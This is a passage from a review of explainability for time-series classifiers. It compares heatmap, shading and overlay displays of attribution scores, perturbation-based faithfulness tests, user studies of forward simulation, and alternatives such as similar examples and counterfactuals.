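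Readers may also judge scores relative to the rest of the plot, even when the scale is fixed. A segment that scores 0.3 would then seem less important beside one that scores 0.9 than beside one that scores 0.1. That would weaken the case for using the same scale for a whole set of plots, because the same colour would seem to mean different things in different plots. The German text study did not find this effect, so the prediction is less certain.

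Weak scores should be easy to miss on a thin coloured line. In the twelve-point series, readers would probably overlook the pale blue at point 10 more often on a 2-pixel line than on a 10-pixel band. But a wide band may make the signal harder to read. Quadri and Rosen report evidence from scatterplots that marks of varying size can interfere with judging position. In the charts by Purdue and colleagues, large markers always meant high values, but in an overlay the band can be narrow where the signal is highest, as it is at the top of the hump. If width interferes with judging position, people asked for the signal's highest point will choose point 4 or point 6 too often.

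Precision and preference conflict, so an experiment should measure both. Each participant would see the same scores shown as shading, a coloured line, a band and a separate plot. They would use each display to find the most important stretch and estimate how two scores compare, and then choose a favourite. The studies so far suggest that participants will find the stretch fastest with shading and bands, and will make the best estimates with the separate plot, but that few will choose it as their favourite.

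## Checking that the marked parts matter to the model

An overlay can be easy to read and still mark the wrong parts of the curve. Researchers often publish these plots with an automatic test of faithfulness, which is how well the scores reflect what the model used. They usually choose a perturbation test, which alters the highest-scoring parts of the signal and measures how the model's output changes.

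### Replacing the highest-scoring points

The software ranks the points of a series by score and replaces the top few per cent with a supposedly neutral value, such as zero. It runs the model on the altered series, records the output, then replaces the next few per cent and repeats. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly, so the area under the curve of output against points replaced should be small.

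In the twelve-point series, points 4 and 6 go first, then points 3 and 5. The table gives invented probabilities of class A for this order, for a random order and for the lowest scores first:

| Points replaced | Highest scores first | Random order | Lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

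If we join the values in each column with straight lines and divide the area under each line by four, the number of steps, we get 0.62, 0.77 and 0.84. The last column rises because the lowest scores belong to the dip, which counted against class A. Another summary, the degradation score, subtracts the first column from the last and averages the difference over the four steps, giving about 0.26. It ranges from −1 to 1, and an uninformative ranking gets zero.

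An insertion test does the reverse, starting from a fully replaced series and putting the highest-scoring points back, so a large area is good. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports typical results for a heartbeat classifier. Removing the top 20% of points cut the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random scores, and inserting the top 30% restored 91.3% of the confidence.

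Such figures are averages over many series, so they may not hold for the one plot a reader is looking at. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran a deletion test on 30 sales series and found a clear average advantage of 0.22 over random order, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the results follow a bell curve, the ranking was no better than random for nearly one series in five.

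Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers have measured faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. Some keep only the highest-scoring points and check whether the prediction stays the same. Others check whether the scores add up to the change in output, a test that SHAP and Integrated Gradients pass by construction.

### What to put in the gap

Replacement values, like the baselines discussed earlier, are rarely neutral. Schlegel and colleagues warned in 2019 that a zero can indicate an anomaly. In the twelve-point series, setting points 4 and 6 to zero leaves a spike of 8 between two drops. The model's output may then fall because the shoulders of the hump are missing, or because the series is unlike any in the training data.

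Their results show how much the choice of replacement matters. For a small convolutional network, they inverted the highest-scoring values by subtracting each from the maximum. Normalised accuracy fell by 0.45 with plain gradient scores and by 0.46 with SHAP, but it also fell by 0.45 when they inverted random points, so the test could not distinguish a good ranking from an arbitrary one. Replacing whole stretches with their own mean worked better. Normalised accuracy then fell by 0.41 for the stretches that LRP scored highest, compared with 0.10 for random stretches.

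Replacing stretches also tests whether a classifier has learned how values depend on each other over time. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that changing single points does not show this.

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, tried 16 replacements for the marked values, including zero, several means, inverted values and values far outside the normal range. They also recorded how far each altered series moved from the original, since a small change that flips the prediction is better evidence than a large one. They propose reporting all this on a standard card, with separate counts for each class.

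The counts by class matter because an attribution method can do well for one class and poorly for another. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five attribution methods on two kinds of neural network and four datasets. They replaced 2% of the points at a time, up to half the series, and calculated degradation scores for each class. On FordB, a set of engine recordings, the three best methods did well for one class and scored close to zero for the other.

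To expose such cases, they subtract a penalty from the average score. With two equally large classes, the penalty is half the difference between the class scores, so the result is the lower of the two. For one network on the similar FordA dataset, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.173 with zero as the replacement value. The penalty reduced this to 0.000, so the whole average came from one class.

Baer and colleagues suspect that the replacement value sometimes resembles what the model has learned to expect from a class. Suppose a fault detector treats flat stretches as normal. Flattening the important part of a faulty series removes the fault and changes the prediction, but doing the same to a normal series only makes it look more normal, so the prediction hardly changes even if the scores are perfect. Their tests with constants from −2 to 2 fit this explanation, because the best constant varied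 with the dataset and the network. They recommend reporting each class separately and using several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes.

### Retraining the model

A method called ROAR keeps altered series from looking strange by also removing the high-scoring points from the training data and training a new model. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed points seem to have mattered.

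Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that this tests the dataset more than the original model. Suppose the original model identifies class A using only the shoulders of the hump, although the height of the summit would work equally well. After the shoulders are removed from every series, the new model learns to use the summit and stays accurate. This shows that the data contain the same information twice, but not that the original model ignored the shoulders.

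They instead prepare the model during training by replacing up to 80% of each series with random noise, in blocks of up to seven points. The test uses the same kind of noise, so the altered series resemble ones the model has already seen, and the researchers can test the model they want to explain.

They compared six attribution methods on three kinds of network and three datasets. Shapley value sampling, a slow method that estimates SHAP scores by adding inputs in random orders, was best or tied for best at finding the most important points in eight of the nine combinations. KernelSHAP, which estimates the same scores by fitting a linear model, did worse than a random ranking in four of the nine. Since both methods estimate the same scores, KernelSHAP probably did badly because its estimates were inaccurate. The label "SHAP" under a plot is therefore weak evidence that its marks are in the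 right place.

Papadeas and colleagues found in preliminary tests that training with noise made classifiers other than neural networks less accurate, so they left it out. In one case, without it, the accuracy of MiniRocket, a fast classifier that is not a deep network, fell slightly and then rose again as noise replaced more of the series. SHAP scores did better with a baseline of zero on the measure by Turbé and colleagues, but better with an average baseline on a deletion and insertion test that filled the gaps with values from the average series of another class.

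### Data with a known relevant region

Researchers don't need to replace anything if they build the data themselves. They add a pattern to random noise at a known position, train a classifier to recognise it, and check whether the high scores fall on the pattern. Le Nguyen and Ifrim did this with the bursts of waves described earlier.

The weakness is that the model need not use the whole pattern. If the known region in the twelve-point series is the hump from point 3 to point 7, but the model uses only the shoulders at points 4 and 6, then scores that mark only those two points are correct, even though they find just two of the five points in the region. The model may also use something outside the region.

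Turbé and colleagues designed artificial data that make such shortcuts harder. Each series has six channels, two of which each contain a short wave at a random position. The class depends on whether the sum of the two frequencies exceeds a threshold, so a network must measure both waves. The other channels sometimes contain square waves as distractions. The researchers know where the waves are, but they still score the attribution methods by perturbation so that the result doesn't depend on their idea of what the network should use.

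In a second study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on the same scores. Each artificial series had 150 points and contained a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend. In each of the eight datasets, the two classes had the same pattern but differed in its height or its length. The known-region test gave better results for the class with the higher or longer pattern in seven datasets, while the perturbation test gave better results for the other class in six. For individual series, the two results were almost unrelated, with average rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.29.

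The results also differ between the two networks, which the averages don't show. With trends of different heights and zero as the replacement value, Integrated Gradients' degradation scores for ResNet were 0.45 for the low trend and 0.05 for the high one. For InceptionTime, they were about zero and 0.72. So the perturbation test has no fixed bias towards one class that a researcher could correct for.

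Baer and colleagues conclude that the two tests measure different things. The known-region test shows whether the marks cover the feature that separates the classes, and the perturbation test shows whether the output is sensitive to the marked points. For raised levels, where both tests gave low scores, the researchers suggest that the attribution methods marked only the edges of the plateau. Someone debugging a model needs to know about sensitivity, but a doctor who hopes to learn where a disease appears in the signal needs the known-region result, which a perturbation test can't provide.

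### Twelve methods on heartbeats

*Signal or noise?*, the comparison of 12 attribution methods, tested the same scores in four experiments. Its data are 873,710 median beats, each a single noise-reduced heartbeat that software calculated from a ten-second recording. The researchers trained ten networks with different random starting values for each of nine diagnoses, 90 in total. They used all but about 2,400 of the beats for training, and the independent test set had 1,351. They generated more than 1.5 million sets of scores.

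The first experiment produced the low correlations between methods reported earlier, although some closely related methods reached 0.96. Low correlations alone do not show that any method is wrong, because methods can measure different quantities, such as a gradient or a contribution relative to a baseline.

In the second experiment, the researchers compared scores across the ten networks for each diagnosis. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input, was the most consistent, with a mean correlation of 0.82. Guided GradCAM was the least consistent, at 0.29. Inconsistent scores can still be faithful, because two networks may reach the same diagnosis in different ways, but such scores are a poor basis for general claims about the disease.

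The third experiment replaced one network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. Scores that explain what the network has learned should then change completely. The correlation with the original scores fell to nearly zero for most methods, but not for plain gradients, SmoothGrad or guided backpropagation, even after every layer had been randomized.

The last experiment was a perturbation test. In each of 30 steps, the researchers took the 1% of points with the largest absolute scores and replaced them with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus some noise. They measured performance by the AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above one without it. The AUROC began above 0.95 and fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad's ranking, which is no better than guessing. It fell to 0.65 with plain gradients and two other methods, to 0.75 with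 most of the rest, and only to 0.92 with GradCAM.

SmoothGrad therefore had the best results for consistency and perturbation, but its scores stayed partly the same after the network was destroyed. This may be because it tends to mark parts of the heartbeat that would matter to almost any classifier, such as the tall central wave. Removing that wave would ruin most predictions even if the scores reflected nothing specific to this network, so the perturbation test alone would not have revealed the problem.

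### Testing the values on the plot

All these tests evaluate the scores, regardless of how they are drawn. A heatmap, a coloured line and a band overlay of the same scores get the same result, so a good result is not evidence that an overlay is better than a heatmap.

Most perturbation tests use only the order of the scores. Squaring the scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.36, 0.25 and 0.01. The order stays the same, so these tests give the same result, but the third mark would almost disappear from the plot.

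Turbé and colleagues also tested whether the size of the scores matches the points' effect on the prediction. If some points hold half of the total positive score, replacing them should cause half the fall caused by replacing all the positively scored points. None of the six methods met this test, and the researchers conclude that the scores work more as a ranking than as amounts. A band whose width is proportional to the score could therefore mislead readers about how much each point matters.

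Even exact SHAP scores can break the rule when parts of the signal interact. In the three-slice example from the section on preparing scores, points 1–4 had an impact of 0.7 and points 5–8 an impact of 0.6, so the first slice had 54% of the positive total. Removing the first slice lowers the output from 1.4 to 0.5, and removing both lowers it to 0.1, so removing the first alone causes 69% of the full drop. The scores divide the credit correctly, but the width of a band doesn't reliably predict what would happen if that part of the signal changed.

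If the scores are processed after the test, the result can stop applying to the plot. The three-point smoothing described earlier makes point 5 the most strongly marked, followed by points 4, 3 and 6. If replacing each point has the same effect as in the invented table, the area under the curve for this order is 0.68. The original order had 0.62 and a random order 0.77, so smoothing removes about 40% of the original order's advantage over random. A paper that tests the original scores but draws the smoothed ones would report 0.62 beside a plot whose order gives 0.68.

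Grouping causes a similar mismatch. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) averages the point-by-point scores of two methods over longer patches before testing them. This allows a fair comparison with a method that scores patches, but the results apply to the averages, not to a plot of the original points. The test should also use the same cut-off as the plot. If a plot colours only scores above 0.3, it marks points 4 and 6, so the test should stop after replacing those two.

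A check can easily overlook the sign of a score. Turbé and colleagues shade the background of heartbeat traces red for positive scores and blue for negative ones, but their measures use only the positive scores. *Signal or noise?* ranks points by absolute score, which mixes parts that support the prediction with parts that count against it. Neither approach checks whether the parts with negative scores actually count against the prediction. A separate test could replace only those parts, which should raise the output if they do count against it, as in the last column of the invented table.

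Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2024), in *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, present a band overlay and a perturbation test. The band surrounds the average heartbeat of a class, and its upper and lower edges show the average positive and negative scores at each moment. In the test, SHAP did better than LIME for normal and abnormal heartbeats together. The test altered individual heartbeats in proportion to their own absolute scores, so it supports the SHAP scores of single heartbeats but does not test the averaged, signed values that form the band.

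The remedy takes little work. The drawing software already has the final values, after all grouping, smoothing and cut-offs, so researchers can run the perturbation test on those. For a band around a class average, they could apply the averaged scores to each heartbeat in the class and check whether the scores still do better than a random order.

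## What non-experts learn from a marked signal

A plot can mark exactly the points a model used and still leave readers unable to tell how the model makes its predictions. Researchers can test readers' understanding with forward simulation, in which people see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output. Someone who understands that a classifier relies on two raised shoulders in a curve should be able to sort new curves the same way.

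### Ways to get the answer without understanding

Researchers who run such a test have to hide the model's output, or people will copy it. The marks can also reveal the output. Suppose red shows evidence for class A and blue shows evidence against it. With additive scores such as SHAP's, a mostly red curve usually means the model predicted class A, so a reader can give that answer without looking at the shape of the signal. A fair test needs marks that show where the evidence is but not which class it supports.

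Prior knowledge is harder to rule out. For *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) visited 14 control room operators in mining and paper pulp production, hid a model's forecast, and asked the operators to predict it from a dashboard. The dashboard showed the weight of each sensor in a separate view and put no attribution marks on the curves. Only 4 of the 13 operators whose strategies the paper counts relied on the explanations. The others read the sensors they normally watch, so a good prediction from one of them is mainly evidence that the operator knows the process, rather than that the explanation helped.

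### Shading on an invented signal

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by using synthetic data. Their 200 participants saw curves over background shading, with no marks on the curves themselves.

Each series had 200 points and began as a random walk, a line that moves up or down by a small random amount at each step. The researchers then added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points long and 1 unit high or deep, at a random position. If the walk's step size of 0.15 is the standard deviation of each step, the walk typically drifts by 0.15 × √30 ≈ 0.8 over 30 points, so each series had accidental peaks and valleys nearly as large as the added one. People needed the shading to tell which one determined the class.

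The study's "AI" was a fixed rule rather than a trained model. It put every series with an added peak in class A and every series with an added valley in class B, so the researchers knew the right explanation for each decision. They shaded the added part, mixed in some noise and smoothed the result to make it look like the output of an attribution method. The shading didn't show whether the added part was a peak or a valley, so participants had to look at the curve to find out.

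The researchers made explanations less correct by moving the shaded region left or right. Moving a 30-point region by 9 points, for example, leaves a 70% overlap with the part that determined the class. Each of the four groups of participants saw explanations with a different overlap (100%, 85%, 70% or 55%), and the shading otherwise looked the same.

The participants came from Prolific, a website for recruiting people to take part in paid studies, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Sixty-six of them reported a technical background. The total row of the paper's demographic table gives 134, but the figures for the four groups show that this row's two columns are swapped. Two thirds of the participants were therefore non-experts in technology, and nobody could have expert knowledge of the signal because it was invented.

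All participants first classified 20 curves and learned after each one what the AI had decided. They then classified 20 more without feedback. The researchers measured understanding by accuracy on this second set. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and even perfect use of the rule might give less than 1, because the random walk sometimes masks the added shape.

| Overlap | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern | Described only the shading |
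|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 | 1 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 | 7 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 | 9 |

### How much misplaced shading matters

Compared with fully correct shading, an overlap of 70% lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points and an overlap of 55% lowered it by 16.5. At 85% overlap, accuracy was 6.6 points lower, but the result is unclear because the 95% confidence interval runs from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

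Baer and colleagues think there is a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors do no more damage, but their data also fit a steady decline that stops at chance. They found that people's accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and they could rule out a ten-point drop there. But people at 70% were already only 4.4 points above chance, so accuracy could not have dropped another ten points unless the shading had made people do worse than guessing.

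Shading with 70% overlap was nearly useless, probably because the researchers introduced the error by shifting the shading to one side. If the summit is in the middle of a 30-point peak, a 9-point shift leaves it 6 points from the edge of the shading. The shading then covers either a short rise, a long fall and 9 points of random walk, or 9 points of random walk, a long rise and a short fall. At 55% overlap, the summit is within two points of the edge, and the shaded part of the peak is mostly a slope. Baer and colleagues mention that the misplaced shading partly highlighted trends, so a participant could describe the marked part accurately and still get the rule wrong.

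Attribution methods also make other kinds of errors. Smoothing spreads the marks to both sides of the relevant points, so the whole peak would still be shaded. Scattered errors would leave gaps in the shading. The figures in the table don't measure how much harm either would do.

They are also hard to connect to the perturbation tests in the previous section, because no formula converts a degradation score of, say, 0.26 into a percentage of overlap. The closest evidence is an experiment with photographs by Colin and colleagues, which Baer and colleagues describe. People predicted a model's output from heatmaps made by different attribution methods. Methods with better faithfulness scores didn't clearly lead to better predictions, and on some datasets they led to worse ones. However, the heatmaps also differed in how cluttered they looked.

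### Fewer than half caught on

The people who saw fully correct shading fell into two clusters, so their mean accuracy of 0.690 describes them poorly. Twenty-three of the 51 reached at least 0.8, and many of the others stayed near chance. Luck can't explain the first cluster, because someone guessing would get 16 or more of 20 right only about 0.6% of the time. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right.

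The group that saw fully correct shading learned quickly, and its average was reliably above chance by the seventh training curve. The averages of the other three groups were never reliably above chance during training.

More than half of the people who had perfect marks, a simple rule and 20 rounds of feedback still didn't reach 0.8. Baer and colleagues can't say why. Readers have to work out for themselves what to look for in the shaded part.

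After the test, the researchers asked everyone to describe the pattern the AI used. Two people marked an answer as right if it mentioned local peaks or troughs. They agreed on 173 of the 200 answers and settled the rest by discussion. With fully correct shading, 14 people named the right pattern, and 12 of them had an accuracy of at least 0.8. Another 11 people reached that accuracy without naming the pattern. Nine of these described something else, and two reported no pattern. With 85% overlap, 17 people named the pattern, but 9 of them scored below 0.8.

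Some of this is noise, because a passing mention of "peaks" counted as a right answer and an abstract curve is hard to describe in a sentence or two. Some people may also have learned which shapes go with which class without putting the rule into words. That may be enough to predict the model's output, but fixing the model requires knowing the rule. Someone who predicts the output well but wrongly believes that the model follows the overall trend will change the wrong thing.

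Stating the rule in words might help. Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn typical examples of each class into short rules, then tested whether another language model and 20 people could use them to predict the classifier's output. The rules helped when the difference between the classes was clear and confined to one part of the series, but did little for trends. The peaks and valleys in the shading study are clear, local differences, but nobody has combined shading with verbal rules.

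### Readers who described only the shading

Twenty-three people in the whole study, a different group from the 23 high scorers, described only the shading. One wrote that the AI "focused on the hot areas". Relying on the shading alone can't lead to right answers, because the researchers placed the peak or valley at random in both classes, so the shading's position doesn't indicate the class.

Background shading makes this mistake easy. Each strip of colour has its own position, width and darkness, so a reader can compare strips across plots and hardly look at the line. This is harder to do with a coloured line, because the peak itself is coloured and the reader has to follow the curve to see where the red starts and ends. That may be the best argument for overlays. Schlegel and Keim worry that shading slows readers down, whereas these 23 people seem to have been looking at the strips instead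 of the line.

But nobody has shown that an overlay prevents the mistake. A participant shown a coloured line could still write that the AI focused on the red parts. A band overlay might even bring the mistake back, because readers can compare the bands' widths without thinking about the curve inside them.

The possible gain is also limited. Six people with fully correct shading described only the shading. If all six were guessing, and an overlay had taught them to apply the rule perfectly, the group's mean accuracy would have risen by 6/51 × 0.5, or about six percentage points. More people (31) named a wrong pattern. Some of them mentioned the location of the shading, a mistake that an overlay might have discouraged. Others mentioned trends or variability, so they had looked at the curve and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and colouring the line would give them no new information.

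### Feeling that one understands

With fully correct shading, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works. At 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI's decisions.

Participants rated five such statements, including ones about how detailed and complete the explanations were. The ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with accuracy (0.24 at most, averaged over the groups). Among people who saw fully correct shading, the correlations with accuracy were modest (0.28 to 0.43), and they came from the high scorers. Among those who scored below 0.8, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.10, so their ratings were practically unrelated to how well they could predict the AI. That split is exploratory and leaves subgroups of only 23 and 28 people, but the result is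 discouraging for anyone who relies on questionnaires.

Asking readers which display they understand better won't settle whether overlays are better than heatmaps. If the marks are even slightly misplaced, as they often will be in practice, readers' answers may be almost unrelated to what they learned.

### No plain curve for comparison

Every participant saw shading, so the study doesn't show how much the shading helped. People with 55% overlap may have done badly because the marks were useless to them, or because the marks distracted them from a peak they might otherwise have found. Telling these explanations apart would require a group that saw the curves without shading.

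The simulated AI was also always right, so a correct explanation of its decision was correct about the data too. Real classifiers sometimes rely on an artefact, like the spike in the semiconductor curves in the first section. Faithful marks then highlight the artefact, which a sensible reader would dismiss, so the reader may need to be told that the model uses it. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately to find out how people interpret such cases.

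*TSFeatLIME* (Ma, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) explains forecasts of monthly figures, such as furniture sales, by scoring single earlier months and averages over several months. In a study with 160 online participants, half saw no explanation, only a line chart of the past 12 months. The other half also saw the scores, but next to the chart and not on the curve, so the study did not test background shading or an overlay.

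The task was counterfactual simulation, a variant of forward simulation in which people predict how the output would change if the input changed. A typical question was whether the forecast would go up, go down or remain stable if the sales for December 2016 had been higher. Each participant answered eight questions. Half of each group had a background in computer science, and the researchers analysed participants with and without that background separately.

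Among people who were not computer scientists, those who saw the explanations scored higher (p = 0.021). The paper gives no mean scores, but we can calculate from its test statistic that a randomly chosen person who saw the explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Among computer scientists the figure was about 50%, meaning neither group tended to score higher (p = 0.958).

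Ma and colleagues conclude that the explanations were more effective for people without a computer science background. That conclusion requires directly comparing the effect in people with and without that background, and the paper doesn't report such a comparison. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a p-value of about 0.1 for the difference, so it could well be due to chance.

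A bigger problem is that the groups differed in more than the picture. After each answer, people in the explanation group also got a text on how to read the scores, which said that raising a value with a positive contribution raises the forecast and raising one with a negative contribution lowers it. That is nearly the answer to the next question. The improvement may have come from the text, the scores or both, and people without a computer science background may have had more to learn from the text. They also took longer, averaging 21 minutes against 17 for their counterparts with the plain chart.

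The study gives some evidence that lay readers can use attribution scores for a time series if someone tells them what the signs mean, but it provides no evidence about where to display the scores.

### An early claim of understandable explanations

In support of their coloured slices, Mujkanovic and colleagues cite *Agnostic local explanation for time series classification* (Guillemé, Termier and colleagues, 2019). The paper introduced LEFTIST, which adapts the approach of LIME and SHAP to time series. Its abstract describes the method's explanations as faithful to the classifier and "understandable by human users". Guillemé's thesis of the same year, *Extraction de connaissances interprétables dans des séries temporelles*, confirms that this description is based partly on a user study of the method's interpretability.

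Neither abstract mentions comparing two ways of drawing the scores, and neither gives a number of participants or a result. A related student project at INSA Rennes, which Guillemé helped supervise, coloured the parts of the series that contributed most in green and those that contributed least in red. This looks like an overlay, and readers who confuse red with green could misread it. Even if the user study used the same colours, showing that people understand one display wouldn't show that they would understand another less well.

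### The missing comparison

Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web found no experiment that showed readers the same time series scores as both a heatmap and a line-plot overlay. One may exist under another name, since authors use "heatmap" and "overlay" loosely. But Schlegel and Keim argued for overlays in 2021 without citing one, and Baer and colleagues still list how to present explanations as a question for future work.

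In similar comparisons using other data, Schuff and colleagues (text) and Zhao and colleagues (photographs) found that the way scores are drawn changes how people judge them. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* also measured how well people performed with each version. Trainee radiologists looked for abnormalities in chest X-rays with the help of an AI system, which marked its findings with an outline, a heatmap or both. They detected 68.2% of abnormal cases with outlines, 70.3% with heatmaps and 71.5% with both. Three of the five trainees preferred the combination, although it also received the highest rating for visual fatigue. With only five readers, these differences in detection are too small to support a conclusion, and an outline around a shadow on an X-ray has no close equivalent on a curve.

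Most of the material for the missing experiment is already available, because Baer and colleagues have published their data and the code that generates the curves. One group would see the fully correct scores as background shading, one as a coloured line and one as a band overlay, while a fourth would see the plain curve. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) used a similar control, giving different sets of users ten forecasting cases with LIME explanations, SHAP explanations or none. All four groups would get the same training, the same test and the same question about the pattern. Using only fully correct scores matters because nearly everyone was guessing at 70% overlap, and the displays can't be compared if nobody learns from them.

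The number of people needed in each group follows from a standard formula for comparing two means:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of accuracy within a group, and δ is the smallest difference that the experiment should be able to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The test should be two-sided because the overlay could turn out worse. Shading frames a region with clear edges, and a coloured line on a jagged signal might not. With σ = 0.237, the spread that Baer and colleagues found for fully correct shading, and a difference of ten percentage points:

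n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.0562 / 0.01 ≈ 88

At the £3 per person that Baer and colleagues paid, paying four groups of 88 people (352 in total) would cost a little over £1,000, plus the website's fees.

This figure depends heavily on the spread. Baer and colleagues planned their own study with a standard deviation of 0.173, which would give only 47 people per group. The actual spread was wider because some people caught on and others didn't. This split also makes a ten-point difference hard for a display to produce. If people who catch on get about 90% right and the rest get 50%, the mean rises by ten points only if a quarter of all participants move from guessing to catching on.

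An overlay that helped only the readers who look just at the shading would raise mean accuracy by six points at most, according to the estimate above. Detecting that difference would take about 245 people per group, so an experiment with 88 could find no significant difference even if the overlay worked as its supporters expect. It would help to report, alongside the mean, how many people in each group reach an accuracy of 0.8 and how many describe only the marks, which is the mistake an overlay should prevent.

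Showing both displays to the same people would normally reduce the number of participants needed, because each person serves as their own comparison. This is awkward in forward simulation, because someone who has worked out the model's rule with shading still knows it when the coloured line appears. The researchers would need a second rule of equal difficulty, and half the participants would have to start with each display.

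## Overlays compared with examples, counterfactuals and text

Even a well-drawn overlay may be the wrong explanation for a lay reader. Software can instead show similar cases, an altered version of the signal that the model would label differently, or a few sentences of text. Several studies have compared these alternatives with marked signals, but none clearly used a line-plot overlay. They mostly used background shading or separate plots of the scores.

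### The vote for similar heartbeats

Much of the doubt about marked signals comes from a study by Jeyakumar and colleagues. They showed 455 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk an input, a neural network's prediction and two explanations of that prediction, and asked them to pick the better explanation. The study collected 4,970 of these choices across images, text, audio and heartbeat traces.

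For heartbeats, three of the explanations came from attribution methods. The fourth showed the most similar heartbeats from the training data. The software measured similarity by comparing activations in the network's last convolutional layer:

similarity = A(x) · A(t) / (|A(x)| × |A(t)|)

Here A(x) is the list of activations for the heartbeat being explained, and A(t) is the list for a training heartbeat. For example, activations of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. The chosen heartbeats are therefore similar in the network's internal representation, but a person might have picked different ones.

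| Explanation of a heartbeat | Comparisons won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 84.8% | ±2.5 points |
| Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) | 42.0% | ±3.5 points |
| Saliency map (gradient scores) | 40.4% | ±3.5 points |
| SHAP | 32.8% | ±3.3 points |

The marked displays scored below 50% mainly because they lost to the examples. If all three lost to the examples equally often, each won only about 15% of those comparisons. Under the same assumption, Grad-CAM++ won about 55% of its comparisons with the other marked displays, saliency maps 53% and SHAP 42%. An overlay would have to more than triple its 15% win rate to match the examples, which seems a lot to expect from changing how it is drawn.

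People also preferred examples for images and audio, but not for text, where LIME's coloured words won 70.4% of their comparisons and similar texts won 43.7%. Readers already understand the words that LIME colours, but a coloured stretch of a heartbeat means little to someone who can't read heartbeats. The similar texts also sometimes seemed unrelated to the input. The vote therefore doesn't show that people dislike highlighting in general.

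### What people were voting on

Participants chose the explanation they thought was better, and nobody tested whether they could predict the network's output. Even in the screening questions for heartbeats, participants saw the true label and only had to say whether the network had got it right. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them work out a model's response to a changed input. Similarly, Baer and colleagues found a weak link between ratings and accuracy for shaded curves.

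People can also vote against a correct explanation. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods lost votes because they marked unexpected places, such as the flat sections mentioned earlier. Similar examples avoid this problem because they don't show which feature mattered. In the semiconductor case from the first section, where a classifier relied on a spurious spike, the nearest training curves would probably all end in the same spike. A reader might notice it, or might just see that the curves look alike and conclude that the classifier works well. Marks on the spike would reassure the reader less, but they would be more useful because they would show what the classifier relied on.

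The drawing style also varied with the attribution method. Grad-CAM++ and saliency maps appeared as background shading, while SHAP appeared as highlighted slices that showed positive and negative contributions. SHAP may have ranked last because of its scores, the way they were drawn, or the extra work of interpreting both positive and negative contributions. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn against concluding that any of the methods is inherently superior.

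*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), a study using photographs, gives better evidence that examples can improve performance. It measured how accurately people worked with an image classifier's help. For lay users, attribution maps were usually no more useful than three similar images. Machine-learning experts also did better with similar images than with Grad-CAM, but only six used the images and five used Grad-CAM. People can recognise the objects in most photographs, so the results may not carry over to unfamiliar signals.

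### The case for counterfactuals

Schlegel and Keim recommend starting with counterfactuals, which are slightly changed versions of an input that would have received a different prediction. Their proposed display shows the original series with its counterfactuals nearby. Attribution scores come next, for a closer look. The user can then edit individual points and see how the prediction changes. They recommend counterfactuals for both specialists and non-specialists, but attribution only for specialists.

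They give two reasons. The vote in the study by Jeyakumar and colleagues is the weaker one, because that study included no counterfactuals. People may like seeing a training example that the network treats as similar, yet be confused by a counterfactual, which shows what would change the network's decision.

Their other reason is that, according to research on human reasoning, people often explain an event by contrasting it with what could have happened instead. *GANterfactual* supports this with an experiment on medical images, in which people without medical training were more satisfied with counterfactual images than with LIME or LRP maps. The researchers argue that a map shows which parts of an image influenced the AI but leaves users to work out why. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* also found the most consistently positive results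 for counterfactuals and other explanations based on examples. However, users can be satisfied with an explanation without understanding it, and an altered medical image may be easier to interpret than an altered curve.

Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, give the usual definition of a counterfactual x′ for an input x:

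minimise cost(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

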